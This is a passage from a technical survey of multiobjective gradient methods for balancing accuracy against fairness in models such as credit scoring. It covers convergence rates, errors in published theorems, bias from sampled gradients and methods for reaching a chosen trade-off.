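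Here μ is the minimum curvature of the objectives. If ημ is 0.01, the bound on the distance halves about every 138 steps. Tanabe and colleagues also prove that u₀ shrinks by a constant factor per step for some objectives that are not strongly convex, including the squared error of a linear model and the squared covariance between group and score.

Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, can speed up convergence on convex problems. *Point Convergence Analysis of the Accelerated Gradient Method for Multiobjective Optimization* (Yin, 2025) describes accelerated methods for which u₀ shrinks in proportion to 1/T². It also proves that the models produced by one such method converge to a single weakly Pareto-optimal model. *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Convex Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) proves that, on convex problems, no method that builds its steps from past gradients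 with adjustable weights can guarantee that the final ‖d‖ shrinks faster than 1/T². The known guarantees for ‖d‖ are weaker than 1/T², so faster methods may exist.

### Step sizes without a known C

Several methods published in 2026 need neither a known C nor repeated halving of the step size. Gonçalves, Grapiglia and Melo (2026), in *An adaptive line-search-free multiobjective gradient method and its iteration-complexity analysis*, set the step size from the directions that the algorithm computes. De Santis and colleagues independently developed a similar method, MO-Adagrad, which moves by d_t/w_t at step t, where

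w_t² = ς + ‖d₀‖² + … + ‖d_t‖²

and ς is a small positive constant. The average of ‖d‖² over T steps is at most a constant divided by T. This is the same rate as before, but the constant can be enormous. With ς = 0.01, the value in their experiments, it is about 3.3 million for the toy problem, compared with 2.53 when C is known.

MO-Adagrad did far better in practice than this bound suggests. It reached ‖d‖ ≤ 0.001 within the computing limit on 89% of 124 two-objective problems, compared with 77% for MGDA with repeated halving, though the halving method needed fewer evaluations when it succeeded. MO-Adagrad's early steps can be too long and raise an objective, so stopping early may leave the developer with a worse model than the initial one.

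The method in *Auto-conditioned Gradient Descent Methods for Multiobjective Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) estimates C from how much each objective curved during earlier steps and keeps the largest estimate. In one setting, the estimate at least doubles whenever it proves much too low. If it starts at 1 and the true C is 1,000, this can happen at most ten times. After the last such increase, every step lowers every objective. The rates are again 1/√T for ‖d‖ and, with convex objectives, 1/T for u₀.

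A second version divides each objective's gradient by an estimate of that objective's curvature. Jiang proves that dividing gradients by positive constants does not change which models are Pareto stationary. The division can still change which of those models the algorithm reaches.

### When is a stationary model Pareto optimal?

For smooth objectives, every Pareto-optimal model is stationary. So is every locally weakly Pareto-optimal model, which is one that no nearby model strictly beats on every objective. This is because a small MGDA step from a non-stationary model would improve every objective. Without convexity, a stationary model may not be even locally weakly Pareto-optimal. For example, a model at a peak of the loss has a zero loss gradient, so it is stationary even if all its neighbours are more accurate and fairer.

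If all the objectives are convex, every stationary model is weakly Pareto optimal. Some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero at a stationary model, so the model minimises the sum of the objectives with the same weights. A model that was strictly better on every objective would have a smaller sum, which is impossible. If all the weights are positive, the model is fully Pareto optimal.

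If all the objectives are strictly convex, every stationary model is Pareto optimal, whatever the weights. Strict convexity means that a line segment joining any two points on an objective's graph lies above the graph everywhere between them, so the weighted sum has only one minimum, which is the stationary model. A model that dominated it would have a sum at least as low and would therefore be a second minimum, which is impossible.

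Fairness objectives are often not strictly convex. Liu and Vicente's squared covariance is convex for a linear model, but it is flat in every direction that leaves the covariance unchanged. The theorems then guarantee only that a stationary model is weakly Pareto optimal, unless the loss has a positive weight.

### Kamani's three theorems

Kamani and colleagues offer three theorems in support of PDO, their bilevel version of MGDA. All three have serious flaws, although a corrected version of Theorem 3 holds.

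Theorem 1 concerns exact solutions of the bilevel problem, which minimises

Ψ(θ) = Σ αᵢ(θ) fᵢ(θ),

where the αᵢ(θ) are the weights that give the shortest average gradient at θ. According to the theorem, every solution is Pareto efficient. The proof argues that a dominating model would have a smaller weighted sum, but it compares the two models using the same weights. Suppose model P has a loss of 0.05 and an unfairness of 0.9, and model Q has a loss of 0.1 and an unfairness of 1. P dominates Q. But if the weights at P are all on unfairness and those at Q all on the loss, then Ψ is 0.9 for P and 0.1 for Q.

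A small example disproves the theorem. Let a model have two parameters, with

L = ½(θ₁ − 2)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)² and U = ½θ₁².

The parameter θ₁ acts as the gap between groups, and θ₂ affects only accuracy. At (0, 0), both U and its gradient are zero, so all the weight goes on U and Ψ is zero. Zero is the lowest possible value of Ψ because neither objective can be negative, so (0, 0) solves the bilevel problem. But (0, 1) has the same unfairness and a lower loss, 2 instead of 2.5.

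Theorem 2 gives a 1/T bound for convex objectives. Its proof treats Ψ as convex because it is a weighted sum of convex functions, but this holds only for fixed weights. In the example with θ₂ = 1 and θ₁ between 0 and 2, the weights are θ₁/2 on the loss and 1 − θ₁/2 on unfairness, so Ψ equals ½θ₁(2 − θ₁), which is concave. The bound also uses the smallest weight each objective had at any step. If the loss had zero weight at one step and unfairness had zero weight at another, both weights in the bound are zero and the bound is uninformative.

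Theorem 3 does not assume convexity and bounds the average squared gradient of Ψ. The full gradient of Ψ includes the effect of changing weights, but PDO's step treats the weights as fixed. At (0.5, 1), the weighted gradients cancel and PDO does not move, but the slope of Ψ along θ₁ stays at 0.5. If "gradient" means the weighted average with fixed weights, the conclusion is correct for exact weights, and the short argument from the descent inequality proves it. For approximate weights, Theorem 3 includes an error term, and removing it requires more weight updates within each step as well as more training steps.

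### The assumption about the inner problem

Theorems 2 and 3 both assume that PDO's inner problem is strongly convex, which requires the objectives' gradients to be linearly independent. At a Pareto-stationary model, they are linearly dependent because some weighted average of them is zero. Taken literally, the assumption would prevent PDO from ever approaching such a model, since with m objectives and a minimum curvature of μ, every weighted average of the gradients would have a squared length of at least μ/(2m).

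The fact that the weights add up to 1 can rescue the assumption. Only changes that preserve this sum matter, so the curvature needs to be positive only in those directions. For two objectives with weights λ and 1 − λ,

second derivative of ‖λg₁ + (1 − λ)g₂‖² with respect to λ = 2‖g₁ − g₂‖².

The second derivative is positive unless the gradients are identical. If they are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the model is stationary, but the second derivative is 32 and the best weights are ½ and ½.

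With m objectives, the m − 1 differences between one gradient and each of the others must be linearly independent. PDO with five groups cannot meet this condition, because its ten pairwise gradients are all linear combinations of the same four vectors.

Kamani and colleagues also use strong convexity to argue that the direction d changes at most in proportion to a change in the model. *Holder continuity of the steepest descent direction for multiobjective optimization* (2018) proves that this bound can fail even for objectives with polynomial gradients. A small change δ in the parameters can change d in proportion to √δ, although the length of d changes at most in proportion to δ. The argument from the descent inequality avoids this problem because it uses only the smoothness of each objective. Zhang and colleagues handle it by adding a small multiple of the weights' squared length to the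 inner problem, which makes the best weights unique and more stable but slightly changes the direction.

### How a zero gap stops training

When the unfairness score is a squared gap, every model with no gap is Pareto stationary, however inaccurate it is. This can prevent training from starting. Developers often start logistic regression with every weight at zero, which gives every applicant a score of zero and the same loss, log 2. The gap is then zero, whether it is measured as the covariance between group and score or as the difference in average loss between repayers in the two groups. The gradient of the squared gap is therefore zero too. Unnormalised MGDA puts all the weight on that gradient, so the model never changes, even though the gradient of the loss is normally not zero.

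None of the rates rules this out. The bound on ‖d‖ holds trivially because ‖d‖ is zero from the start. The merit function u₀ cannot exceed the unfairness score, because another model can at most reduce that score to zero. A model with an unfairness score of 0.001 therefore has a u₀ of at most 0.001, however high its loss.

Strict convexity doesn't rule out useless models either. If the developer adds a small multiple of ‖θ‖² to both objectives, they become strictly convex. The zero-weight model is then the only minimum of the unfairness objective, so it is fully Pareto optimal. It is the fairest point on the front, but it gives every applicant the same score.

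Starting close to a zero gap is almost as bad. As long as both objectives have positive weights, MGDA lowers them at the same first-order rate, so the loss can fall only about as far as the unfairness score can. In the two-parameter example, the unfairness score at (0.01, 0) is 0.00005. Starting there with very small steps, MGDA lowers the loss by only 0.00005 and stops near (0, 0.02). Moving from there to (0, 1) would lower the loss by another 0.48 without creating a gap. Gradient descent on a weighted sum would raise θ₂ to 1, because unfairness does not depend on θ₂.

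If the gap is not exactly zero, normalising the gradients helps because it keeps MGDA moving until the two gradients point in opposite directions. With a fixed step size, MGDA can overshoot the zero-gap models and temporarily increase unfairness. When the gap is exactly zero, the fairness gradient has no direction to normalise, so the developer needs a different starting point or a special rule. Padh and colleagues add a tenth of the loss to the fairness objective, which also works when the gap is zero.

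### How the starting point decides the trade-off

Even when stationary models are Pareto optimal, the theorems do not determine which one MGDA finds. In the toy problem, every x from −1 to 1 is stationary, so MGDA does not move from any of them. With a step size of ½, starting to the right of 1 leads to x = 1, where the loss is lowest, and starting to the left of −1 leads to x = −1, where unfairness is lowest. MGDA reaches the even compromise at x = 0 only if it starts there.

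With more parameters, gradient descent can reach the Pareto front by more routes, and where it ends depends on where it starts. If one objective is lowest at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0) in a plane, a start at (0, 1) leads by symmetry to the even compromise at (0, 0). Other starts lead to other points on the line between the two minima. When a developer trains a neural network from random weights, the resulting trade-off therefore depends partly on chance.

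Fliege and colleagues describe the convergence as "global in the sense of being independent of the starting point". The guarantee applies from any starting point, but different starting points can lead to different models, even when both objectives are strongly convex. For example, with L = ½(x − 2)² and U = ½x², every x from 0 to 2 is both stationary and Pareto optimal, and the unfairness score U ranges from 0 to 2.

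### What a solved constraint guarantees

No convergence rate for MGDA guarantees a particular level of fairness. But small enough steps with exact gradients never raise the unfairness score, so a model that starts within a limit ε on that score will stay within it.

Solving the constrained problem guarantees that the unfairness score U is at most ε, whatever the starting point. In the one-parameter example with strongly convex objectives, setting ε = 0.02 gives x = 0.2 and a loss of 1.62. MGDA started at x = 1.5 stays there, with an unfairness score of 1.125, and this result is consistent with its convergence theorems.

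For neural networks, a constrained solver may stop at a model that is inaccurate or breaks the limit. The developer can detect a broken limit by checking whether U exceeds ε, but can't tell from a small ‖d‖ whether a model is fair enough. If the solver returns a model that meets the limit but is not yet stationary, the developer can then use MGDA to lower its loss without raising its unfairness score.

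## What remains of the guarantees when gradients come from samples?

The theorems so far assume that every step uses all the training data. Developers of large models usually estimate each gradient from a batch, a small random sample of the records, because using all the data at every step takes too long. The stochastic multi-gradient method (SMG) is MGDA with these estimates in place of exact gradients. When there are several objectives, the errors in the estimates do not average out over many steps as they do with a single objective, and a step can also raise an objective.

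### Why unbiased gradients give a biased step

Suppose a model has one parameter, and the loss and the unfairness score both have a true slope of 0.5. Each batch estimates each slope as either 1.5 or −0.5, independently and with equal probability. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average. With exact slopes, the shortest weighted average is 0.5. With estimated slopes, it varies:

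| Estimated slopes | Probability | Shortest weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | ¼ | 1.5 |
| 1.5 and −0.5, in either order | ½ | 0 |
| −0.5 and −0.5 | ¼ | −0.5 |

The mean is 0.25, so the model moves half as fast as it should. One step in four raises both objectives.

The bias arises because the weights depend on the same noise as the gradients. When the estimates disagree, MGDA puts a weight of ¾ on the slope of −0.5 and only ¼ on the slope of 1.5, so the errors no longer cancel. Weights fixed in advance would give the correct mean of 0.5. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning*, trace this bias to the weight formula, which is not linear in the gradients.

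With skewed noise, the average step can point in the wrong direction. If each objective's slope is independently estimated as 5 with probability ¼ and −1 with probability ¾, the true slope is still 0.5. But the shortest weighted average of the two estimates is 5 with probability 1/16, −1 with probability 9/16 and otherwise 0, so its mean is −0.25. The model therefore drifts uphill on both objectives, and taking smaller steps slows the drift but doesn't reverse it.

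Liu and Vicente measured the bias on two sets of 3,000 artificial gradients, drawing 10,000 batches of each size. The bias shrank as the batches grew and vanished when each batch contained all the data. Fernando's group added random noise to the gradients of a two-objective test problem. SMG and PCGrad failed to reach the Pareto front from some starting points, while MGDA with exact gradients reached it from all of them.

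### Remedies for the bias

SMG addresses this by using larger batches as training goes on. In the first example, averaging 100 estimates of each slope brings the mean step to 0.44, and averaging 10,000 brings it to 0.494. Liu and Vicente's analysis requires the typical error in each gradient to shrink in proportion to the step size. Since the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, steps that shrink like 1/√t need batches that grow like t, and steps that shrink like 1/t need batches that grow like t².

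Their convergence rates, 1/√t for convex objectives and 1/t for strongly convex ones, do not cover neural networks. The main theorem bounds the difference between two weighted sums with different weights, and they acknowledge that this difference need not be positive. They also assume that the best weights change at most in proportion to the change in the gradients. Chen points out that this is false in general. If two gradients nearly coincide, a little noise can move all the weight from one to the other.

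MoCo (multi-objective gradient correction), the method that Fernnado and colleagues propose, keeps the batch size fixed and reduces the noise by averaging over time. It stores a tracked gradient yᵢ for each objective and updates it with each new batch gradient ĝᵢ:

yᵢ ← yᵢ + β(ĝᵢ − yᵢ)

With β = 0.1, the tracked gradient keeps 90% of its old value at each step. MoCo uses the tracked gradients to adjust the objectives' weights and to update the model. If the model changes slowly enough, the tracked gradients approach the exact ones. A later version, MoCo+, also computes each new batch's gradients at the previous model to correct for the model's change between steps.

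To improve the weights by gradient descent, a method needs the dot product of each gradient with the current weighted average of the gradients. If both factors come from the same batch, their errors are correlated and the product is biased, so MoDo takes them from two independent batches. SDMGrad, from *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning* (Xiao, Ban and Ji, 2023), uses a similar approach and draws a third batch for the model's step. The weights are then independent of the noise in that step, so the step's mean in the first example is exactly 0.5.

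CR-MOGM (2022) smooths the weights instead of the gradients. If it combines 90% of the old weights with 10% of the weights computed from the new batch, the mean step in the example is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.475, provided the old weights are independent of the new batch.

*Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (Huang and Chen, 2026) proposes MoRe, which switches between MGDA and fixed weights. With two objectives, MoRe calculates ½‖ĝ₁ − ĝ₂‖² for each batch and takes the MGDA step if the result is at or above a threshold. Otherwise it uses fixed weights, such as ½ and ½. Below the threshold, the two gradients are nearly equal, so the best weights are sensitive to noise, but every choice of weights gives almost the same step.

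With more objectives, MoRe switches to fixed weights whenever the differences between the gradients are close to linearly dependent, even if the gradients themselves are far apart, and the resulting step can raise an objective. In Kamani's formulation with five groups, the differences are always linearly dependent, so MoRe would use fixed weights at every step and amount to minimizing a weighted sum of the objectives.

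Stabilising the weights can also change which trade-off the model reaches. *An Adaptive Projected-Gradient Algorithm for Sample-Average Approximations of Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) adds ρ times the squared length of the weight vector to the problem that determines the weights, which pulls them towards equality. In a test on a two-parameter version of the toy problem with two dips, the model started halfway between the dips. When ρ started at 0.001, both objectives ended at 0.861. When it started at 1, they ended at 0.9996 and 0.026, probably because nearly equal weights push a model away from the middle of a bulging front, as they do in a weighted sum.

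### Why the length of the direction suffices

Until 2026, the best bound for SMG without convexity was Õ(T^(−1/4)) on the squared length ‖d‖² of the exact MGDA direction after T steps, where Õ omits logarithmic factors. The proof, from 2024, compared the direction calculated from a batch with the exact direction, and these can differ much more than the batch gradients differ from the exact gradients.

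Huang and Chen give an example of how sensitive the direction is to small changes in the gradients. For the gradients (0.99, 0.0995) and (1, 0), the shortest weighted average is the first gradient. If the entry 0.99 rises to 1, the shortest average becomes the second gradient. This change of 0.01 in one entry moves the direction by 0.1 but changes its length only from 0.995 to 1.

In July 2026, Chen improved the bound to Õ(1/T) for batches that grow in proportion to t, using only the length. Let gᵢ be the exact gradient of objective i, ĝᵢ its batch estimate, and d̂ the MGDA direction calculated from the batch. The argument has three steps:

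1. The descent inequality holds for the batch's own gradients, so ĝᵢ · d̂ ≤ −‖d̂‖². Replacing ĝᵢ with the exact gradient gives gᵢ · d̂ ≤ −½‖d̂‖² + ½‖ĝᵢ − gᵢ‖².
2. With a step size η of at most 1/(2C), objective i therefore falls by at least (η/4)‖d̂‖² − (η/2)‖ĝᵢ − gᵢ‖².
3. Applying the batch's weights to the exact gradients gives a vector no longer than ‖d̂‖ + E, where E² is the sum of the squared errors in the gradients. The exact direction d is the shortest such average, so ‖d‖ ≤ ‖d̂‖ + E.

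Nothing here requires d and d̂ to point the same way. Adding up T steps, with m objectives and B_t records in batch t, gives

average expected ‖d‖² ≤ 8Δ/(ηT) + (4 + 2m)σ² × average of 1/B_t.

Δ is again the smallest distance from an objective's starting value to its lowest possible value. The noise in each batch gradient has variance at most σ²/B_t. This error enters Chen's bound as a variance, proportional to 1/B_t, but entered the earlier proof as roughly the fourth root of the variance. If B_t is proportional to t, the average of 1/B_t over T steps is at most proportional to (1 + log T)/T, which gives the new rate. If the batch size is fixed, the bound's second term never shrinks. The skewed example shows that this is a real problem, not only a weakness of the proof.

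The proof strategy came from ChatGPT 5.4. Chen was preparing solutions for a graduate course and expected the model to reproduce a published argument, but it produced a better one, which Chen checked and reorganised. An earlier question in the homework asked for a proof that the length of the direction changes at most in proportion to the change in the parameters, which may have helped the model find the argument. Two of six sampled student submissions, both written with language models, used the same strategy, and one of them completed the proof.

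The guarantee applies to a model chosen at random from those visited during training, not to the final one, which developers usually keep. Identifying the best of these models would require computing exact gradients.

### What the rates cost in data

The table gives bounds on ‖d‖² after T steps and after the method has used N records, counting repeats. All the bounds assume smooth objectives and bounded noise.

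| Method | Batch size | Bound in steps | Bound in records | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMG, 2024 proof | grows like t | Õ(T^(−1/4)) | Õ(N^(−1/8)) | bounded gradients |
| SMG, Chen's proof | grows like t | Õ(1/T) | Õ(N^(−1/2)) | none |
| MoRe | grows like t | Õ(1/T) | Õ(N^(−1/2)) | none |
| MoCo, first theorem | fixed | T^(−1/12) | N^(−1/12) | bounded gradients |
| MoCo, best theorem | fixed | T^(−1/2) | N^(−1/2) | bounded gradients and objective values |
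| MoCo with exact weights | fixed | T^(−1/2) | N^(−1/2) | none |
| MoCo+ with exact weights | fixed | Õ(T^(−2/3)) | Õ(N^(−2/3)) | none |
| MoDo | fixed | T^(−1/2) | N^(−1/2) | objective values need not be bounded |
| CR-MOGM | fixed | T^(−1/4) or T^(−1/2) | the same | bounded objective values |

"Exact weights" means the method solves for the best weights at every step instead of adjusting them gradually. Chen proved both results. Chen lists the slower rate for CR-MOGM, while Huang and Chen list the faster one. Chen also lists MoRe at Õ(T^(−1/2)), but Huang and Chen's proof gives Õ(1/T).

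Chen's proof brings SMG's convergence rate level with MoDo's when measured by records used. The new SMG rate, 1/T, is much faster than MoDo's when measured by steps, but SMG's batches grow with each step. If batch t contains t records, T steps use N ≈ T²/2 records, so 1/T becomes roughly N^(−1/2).

The constants can also be large. In the toy problem, about 25,000 steps with exact gradients guarantee that ‖d‖ has been 0.01 or less at least once. If instead each record's gradient has a variance of 1 and batch t contains t records, Chen's bound on the average ‖d‖² with the largest permitted step size falls to 0.0001 only after about 1.4 million steps. Those steps use about a trillion records, whereas 25,000 exact steps on a training set of 50,000 people use 1.25 billion. Sampling may work much better in practice than the bound suggests, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer it to exact gradients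 here.

A fast rate does not show that a method improves all the objectives together. MoRe's rate is the same for every threshold, including one so high that the method always uses fixed weights. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a weighted sum therefore has the same guarantee. Xiao and colleagues report that MoDo and SDMGrad need a number of records proportional to 1/ε² to reach a stationarity error of ε. If the average direction must also stay within about ε of the exact MGDA direction, the number rises to 1/ε⁸ for MoDo and 1/ε⁶ for SDMGrad. With this added requirement, making ε ten times smaller takes a million times as much data even with SDMGrad, instead of a hundred times as much.

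### Fairness gaps calculated on a batch

All these results assume that each objective's batch gradient is right on average, or at least that its bias fades during training. Average losses meet this condition, whether over everyone or within one group, because they are averages over people. A squared fairness gap does not. If the gap measured on a batch is right on average, then

average of (batch gap)² = (true gap)² + variance of the batch gap.

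The excess can be much larger than the true squared gap. Suppose the average losses of repayers in two groups differ by 0.1, and individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. If a batch contains 30 repayers from group 0 and two from group 1, the variance of the batch gap is 0.25/30 + 0.25/2, or about 0.133. The squared batch gap then averages about 0.143, while the true squared gap is 0.01. Almost all of the excess comes from having only two repayers from group 1.

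The variance depends on the model, so it changes the gradient, whereas a constant excess would not affect training. Suppose an applicant's score is θx, where x is 1 for every repayer in group 0 and either 0 or 2, with equal probability, for repayers in group 1. Both groups have an average score of θ, so the true gap is zero for every θ. But if a batch contains one repayer from group 1, the batch gap is θ or −θ. Half the squared gap is θ²/2 in both cases, and its slope is θ. Every batch therefore pushes θ towards zero, where everyone gets the same score and the model is useless. With n group 1 repayers in each batch, the average slope is θ/n. The same error affects a fairness penalty or a Lagrangian method that uses this gradient.

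Using two independent batches removes the bias. The gradient of half the squared gap is the gap times the gradient of the gap, so the developer can estimate the gap from one batch and its gradient from the other. In the example, the gap estimate is θ or −θ and the gradient estimate is 1 or −1. Because the two estimates are independent, their product averages zero, which is the correct gradient. Single estimates are still noisy, and MGDA's weights still introduce their own bias, so the developer also needs one of the remedies above.

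Another option is to keep a running average z of the gap and multiply it by the batch's estimate of the gap's gradient. This fits a nested version of MoCo, in which one objective depends on the solution of another estimation problem. Fernando and colleagues allow biased gradients in this version if the bias shrinks as training continues. The bias of the running average can shrink, unlike that of a squared gap computed on batches of fixed size.

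Small groups cause a further difficulty. If a group makes up 1% of the records, 53% of random batches of 64 contain nobody from it, which leaves the gap undefined. Equal opportunity counts only people who would repay, so if half the group would repay, 73% of batches have no relevant member. A developer can instead draw a fixed number of people from each group and reweight the overall loss to match the groups' real shares. This also keeps estimates of the group losses unbiased, so using group losses as the objectives avoids the squared-gap problem.

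If training starts with every weight at zero, the gap is exactly zero on every batch. Unnormalised SMG therefore stops at the first step, as MGDA does, even with sampling noise.

### From the training data to new people

A model that is exactly Pareto stationary on the training data may not be Pareto stationary for the population it will serve. Li and colleagues bound the difference with an argument like Chen's. The length of the MGDA direction on the training data differs from its length on the population by at most the total error in the gradients. As the training set grows, this error shrinks to zero throughout any bounded region of parameters. If the increasingly accurate solutions approach a model, that model is therefore Pareto stationary for the population.

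They also give a number of records that guarantees an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ:

N ≥ (32 p m M²/ε²) × [log(2pm/δ) + log K]

Here p is the number of parameters, m the number of objectives, M the maximum length of one person's gradient, and K the number of small balls needed to cover the region. For a model with ten parameters in a ball of radius 1, two objectives, M = 1 and gradients that change by at most 1 per unit of distance, an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 3.5 million records. Because log K is roughly proportional to p, the number of records required grows roughly with the square of p, and it is far too large to be useful for modern neural networks.

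Li's analysis covers objectives that are averages over individuals, so it does not apply directly to a squared gap. It also concerns stationarity, and a stationary model can have a gap of any size. One of Li's experiments used the losses of two subgroups of breast cancer records as objectives. Li's method was 97.4% accurate on new records, compared with 95.7% and 94.8% for two versions of SMG. Li reports only overall accuracy, so the results do not show whether the balance between the subgroups held on new records.

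With large networks, training data is an even weaker guide to fairness because differences between groups may appear only on new data, as in Zietlow's experiments on faces. Removing the noise from the gradients does not solve this problem. When Huang and Chen trained a network to recognise objects in four styles of image, MGDA with exact gradients did worse on new images than SMG. On average, MGDA's accuracy was 7.4% below that of models trained separately for each style, while SMG's was 4.4% below.

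The developer therefore has to measure the gap on people who were not in the training data, and small groups again limit the precision. If the model accepts 70 of 100 held-out repayers from a group, the 95% margin of error on that acceptance rate is about 9 percentage points. Even if the other group's rate were known exactly, a measured gap of zero would be compatible with a real gap of 9 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,000 repayers from the smaller group. If the developer uses the same people to pick the fairest of many models, the chosen model's measured gap will tend to be smaller than its real gap, so the developer needs a new sample for the final check.

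## How can a method reach a chosen trade-off or map the whole front?

MGDA and its sampled versions return one model, whose trade-off depends partly on where training starts. A bank that wants a particular trade-off, or wants to compare all those available, needs more control. Some methods keep many models at once, and others steer a single model towards a stated preference. The older alternative is to solve the constrained problem repeatedly, with a different limit ε each time.

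### Growing a list of models

Liu and Vicente's Pareto-front SMG (PF-SMG), which Liu and Vicente introduced alongside their analysis of SMG, keeps a list of models. In the fairness experiments of Liu and Vicente, the list starts with five random models. Each round has three steps:

1. Add slightly altered copies of each model to the list.
2. Run SMG several times from every model, for a few steps each time, and add the final models to the list.
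3. Delete every model that another model on the list dominates.

Runs from the same model end in different places because they use different batches, so the noise that causes trouble for SMG is useful here. MGDA with exact gradients never moves a model that has reached the front, but a noisy step can move it along the front. In the toy problem with two dips, an altered copy of x = 0.5 that ends at 0.45 is also Pareto optimal, so it is not deleted, and the list gradually spreads across the front.

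On census income data with sex as the sensitive attribute, Liu and Vicente ran SMG twice from each model, for three steps each time. Even without altered copies, this can triple the list in each round, so five models could become more than 1,500 in six rounds if none dominated another. The algorithm stops when the list exceeds 1,500 models or any chain of SMG steps exceeds 1,000. It also removes some models from crowded parts of the front. When new data arrive, the developer can start the next run from models on the current front.

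A new model takes only three more steps, because its run starts from a model already on the list. The developer still has to evaluate every objective for every model and store all the models. That is easy for logistic regression, but 1,500 copies of a network with 65 million four-byte parameters take up 390 gigabytes.

The user doesn't have to choose a weight or a limit in advance, but does have to tune the step sizes, batch sizes and run lengths. Liu and Vicente picked the settings whose front contained the most accurate model on validation data. This criterion doesn't measure how well the front covers the fairer trade-offs.

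They also acknowledge that they know of no convergence result for the whole front, apart from methods that amount to testing points densely throughout the parameter space. *Effective Front-Descent Algorithms with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) later proved a partial result for related algorithms that use exact gradients: a model and its successors in later rounds approach Pareto-stationary models. This theorem does not prove that the models will cover the front, because a list whose models all gather at one end would also satisfy it.

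The front becomes much harder to cover as objectives are added. With three objectives, the front is usually a two-dimensional surface, and 1,500 models spread evenly in a grid would give about 39 points along each dimension. With eleven objectives, the front usually has ten dimensions, and 1,500 models would give only about two points along each.

One way to avoid this is to merge objectives. For the five racial categories in the census data, Liu and Vicente compute a squared covariance zᵢ for each category and combine them into a smooth approximation of their maximum:

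Σ zᵢ exp(8zᵢ) / Σ exp(8zᵢ)

This approximation is poor when the covariances are small. For two values of 0.01 and 0.04, it gives 0.027, which is much closer to their average, 0.025, than to their maximum. One badly treated group may therefore affect training less than it would under a true maximum.

PF-SMG remains in use. *Stochastic set-valued optimization and its application to robust learning* (2026) uses it to approximate fronts, after replacing non-smooth objectives with smooth ones.

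### Steering towards a preferred ratio

PB-PDO (preference-based Pareto descent optimisation), which Kamani and colleagues built on PDO, aims for a chosen point on the front. The user gives each objective hᵢ a positive preference πᵢ, and the target is a Pareto-optimal model with

π₁h₁ = π₂h₂ = … = π_m h_m.

On a graph of the objectives, the points that satisfy these equations form a straight line through the origin, called the preference line. In the toy problem, preferences select the same models as Chebyshev weights do, so equal preferences give x = 0.

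To measure the distance from the line, PB-PDO converts the weighted objectives into shares that add up to 1, and then computes how far those shares are from equal:

σᵢ = exp(πᵢhᵢ) / Σ exp(πⱼhⱼ)

D = Σ σᵢ log(mσᵢ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the shares and an equal split, and it is zero on the preference line. The algorithm adds D as an objective and looks for a step that lowers all the objectives, including D. The gradient of D is a weighted sum of gradients the algorithm already has, so computing it requires no additional backward pass.

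Kamani and colleagues identify two situations in which this would stall:

- The model reaches the preference line before it reaches the front. The gradient of D is then zero, so the shortest weighted average is also zero, although all the original objectives could still improve. When the gradient of D is shorter than a small threshold, PB-PDO therefore drops D and takes an ordinary PDO step.
- The model reaches the front before it reaches the line. No step can then lower every objective. When the combined direction is very short compared with the gradient of D, PB-PDO follows the gradient of D alone, which moves the model along the front.

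In the toy problem with equal preferences, the second rule moves a model from x = 1 to x = 0, and every model on the way is Pareto optimal. One loss rises from 0 to 0.632 during this move, so the claim by Kamani and colleagues that their method uses only descent directions is true only of D.

The second rule also solves the zero-gap problem that stops plain MGDA. When logistic regression starts with every weight at zero and the preferences are equal, the gradient of D is 0.15 times the gradient of the loss, so a descent step on D lowers the loss and training can begin.

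A developer can get many models from one run by keeping the nondominated ones from the whole path. On the census data, ten runs with different preferences produced more than 15,000 models. Many of these must be almost identical, since they come from consecutive steps, and nothing guarantees that they cover the front. Kamani's convergence theorems are about PDO, not PB-PDO.

With three or more groups, the preference line may also be impossible to reach. Suppose there are three groups and the user gives the same preference to all three pairwise gaps. The largest gap is the sum of the other two, so the gaps can be equal only if they are all zero, and the equations then require the loss to be zero as well. Kamani and colleagues say that PB-PDO finds the closest point on the front in such cases, but the user can't tell in advance which trade-off that will be.

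### Controlling the ratio with noisy gradients

Du and colleagues designed Controllable Pareto Trade-off (CPT) for language classifiers trained on batches. The user specifies the desired ratio of fairness loss to classification loss as a reference vector. A vector of (2, 1) sets the target fairness loss at twice the classification loss, which favours accuracy.

CPT trains the model in two stages. While the ratio is too far from the target, CPT reduces only the loss that is too large relative to the other. Once the ratio is close enough, CPT applies MGDA to the fairness loss, the classification loss and a KL divergence that measures the remaining error in the ratio. If the ratio drifts too far from the target again, CPT returns to the first stage.

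CPT makes the direction less noisy in two ways. It uses moving averages of the gradients, partly because a batch may contain nobody from some group. It also ignores the gradient entries of parameters whose size is below a chosen fraction of the average. CPT leaves those parameters unchanged during that step, so MGDA still finds a common descent direction for the averaged gradients.

The correction stage brings the model close to the preference line, where the gradient of the divergence is small. This seems to make Kamani's first kind of stall more likely, and CPT has no special rule for it. Sampling noise may keep the model moving in practice.

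The user's chosen ratio does not fully determine the trade-off, because the averaging also affects it. With a reference vector of (1, 1), raising the weight on past fairness gradients from 0.80 to 0.88 lowered the fairness loss and raised the classification loss. Each vector needs its own training run, which yields one model, and Du and colleagues tried six vectors. They support the method with experiments instead of a convergence theorem.

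### Adding limits to the multi-objective problem

A ratio between a classification loss and a fairness surrogate means little to a regulator, who is more likely to set a limit. *FERERO* (Chen, Saif and colleagues, 2024) includes limits in multi-objective training by minimising several objectives subject to constraints that are linear in those objectives. One of its examples improves accuracy and fairness while keeping fairness above a threshold. A fixed ratio can also be written as such a constraint.

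For the limit U ≤ ε, each step solves a problem similar to MGDA's with an extra condition:

∇U · d ≤ c(ε − U)

Here c is a positive constant. With c = 1, a limit of 0.05 and a current unfairness of 0.08, the step must lower unfairness at a rate of at least 0.03, even if this raises the loss. Training can therefore start from a model that exceeds the limit.

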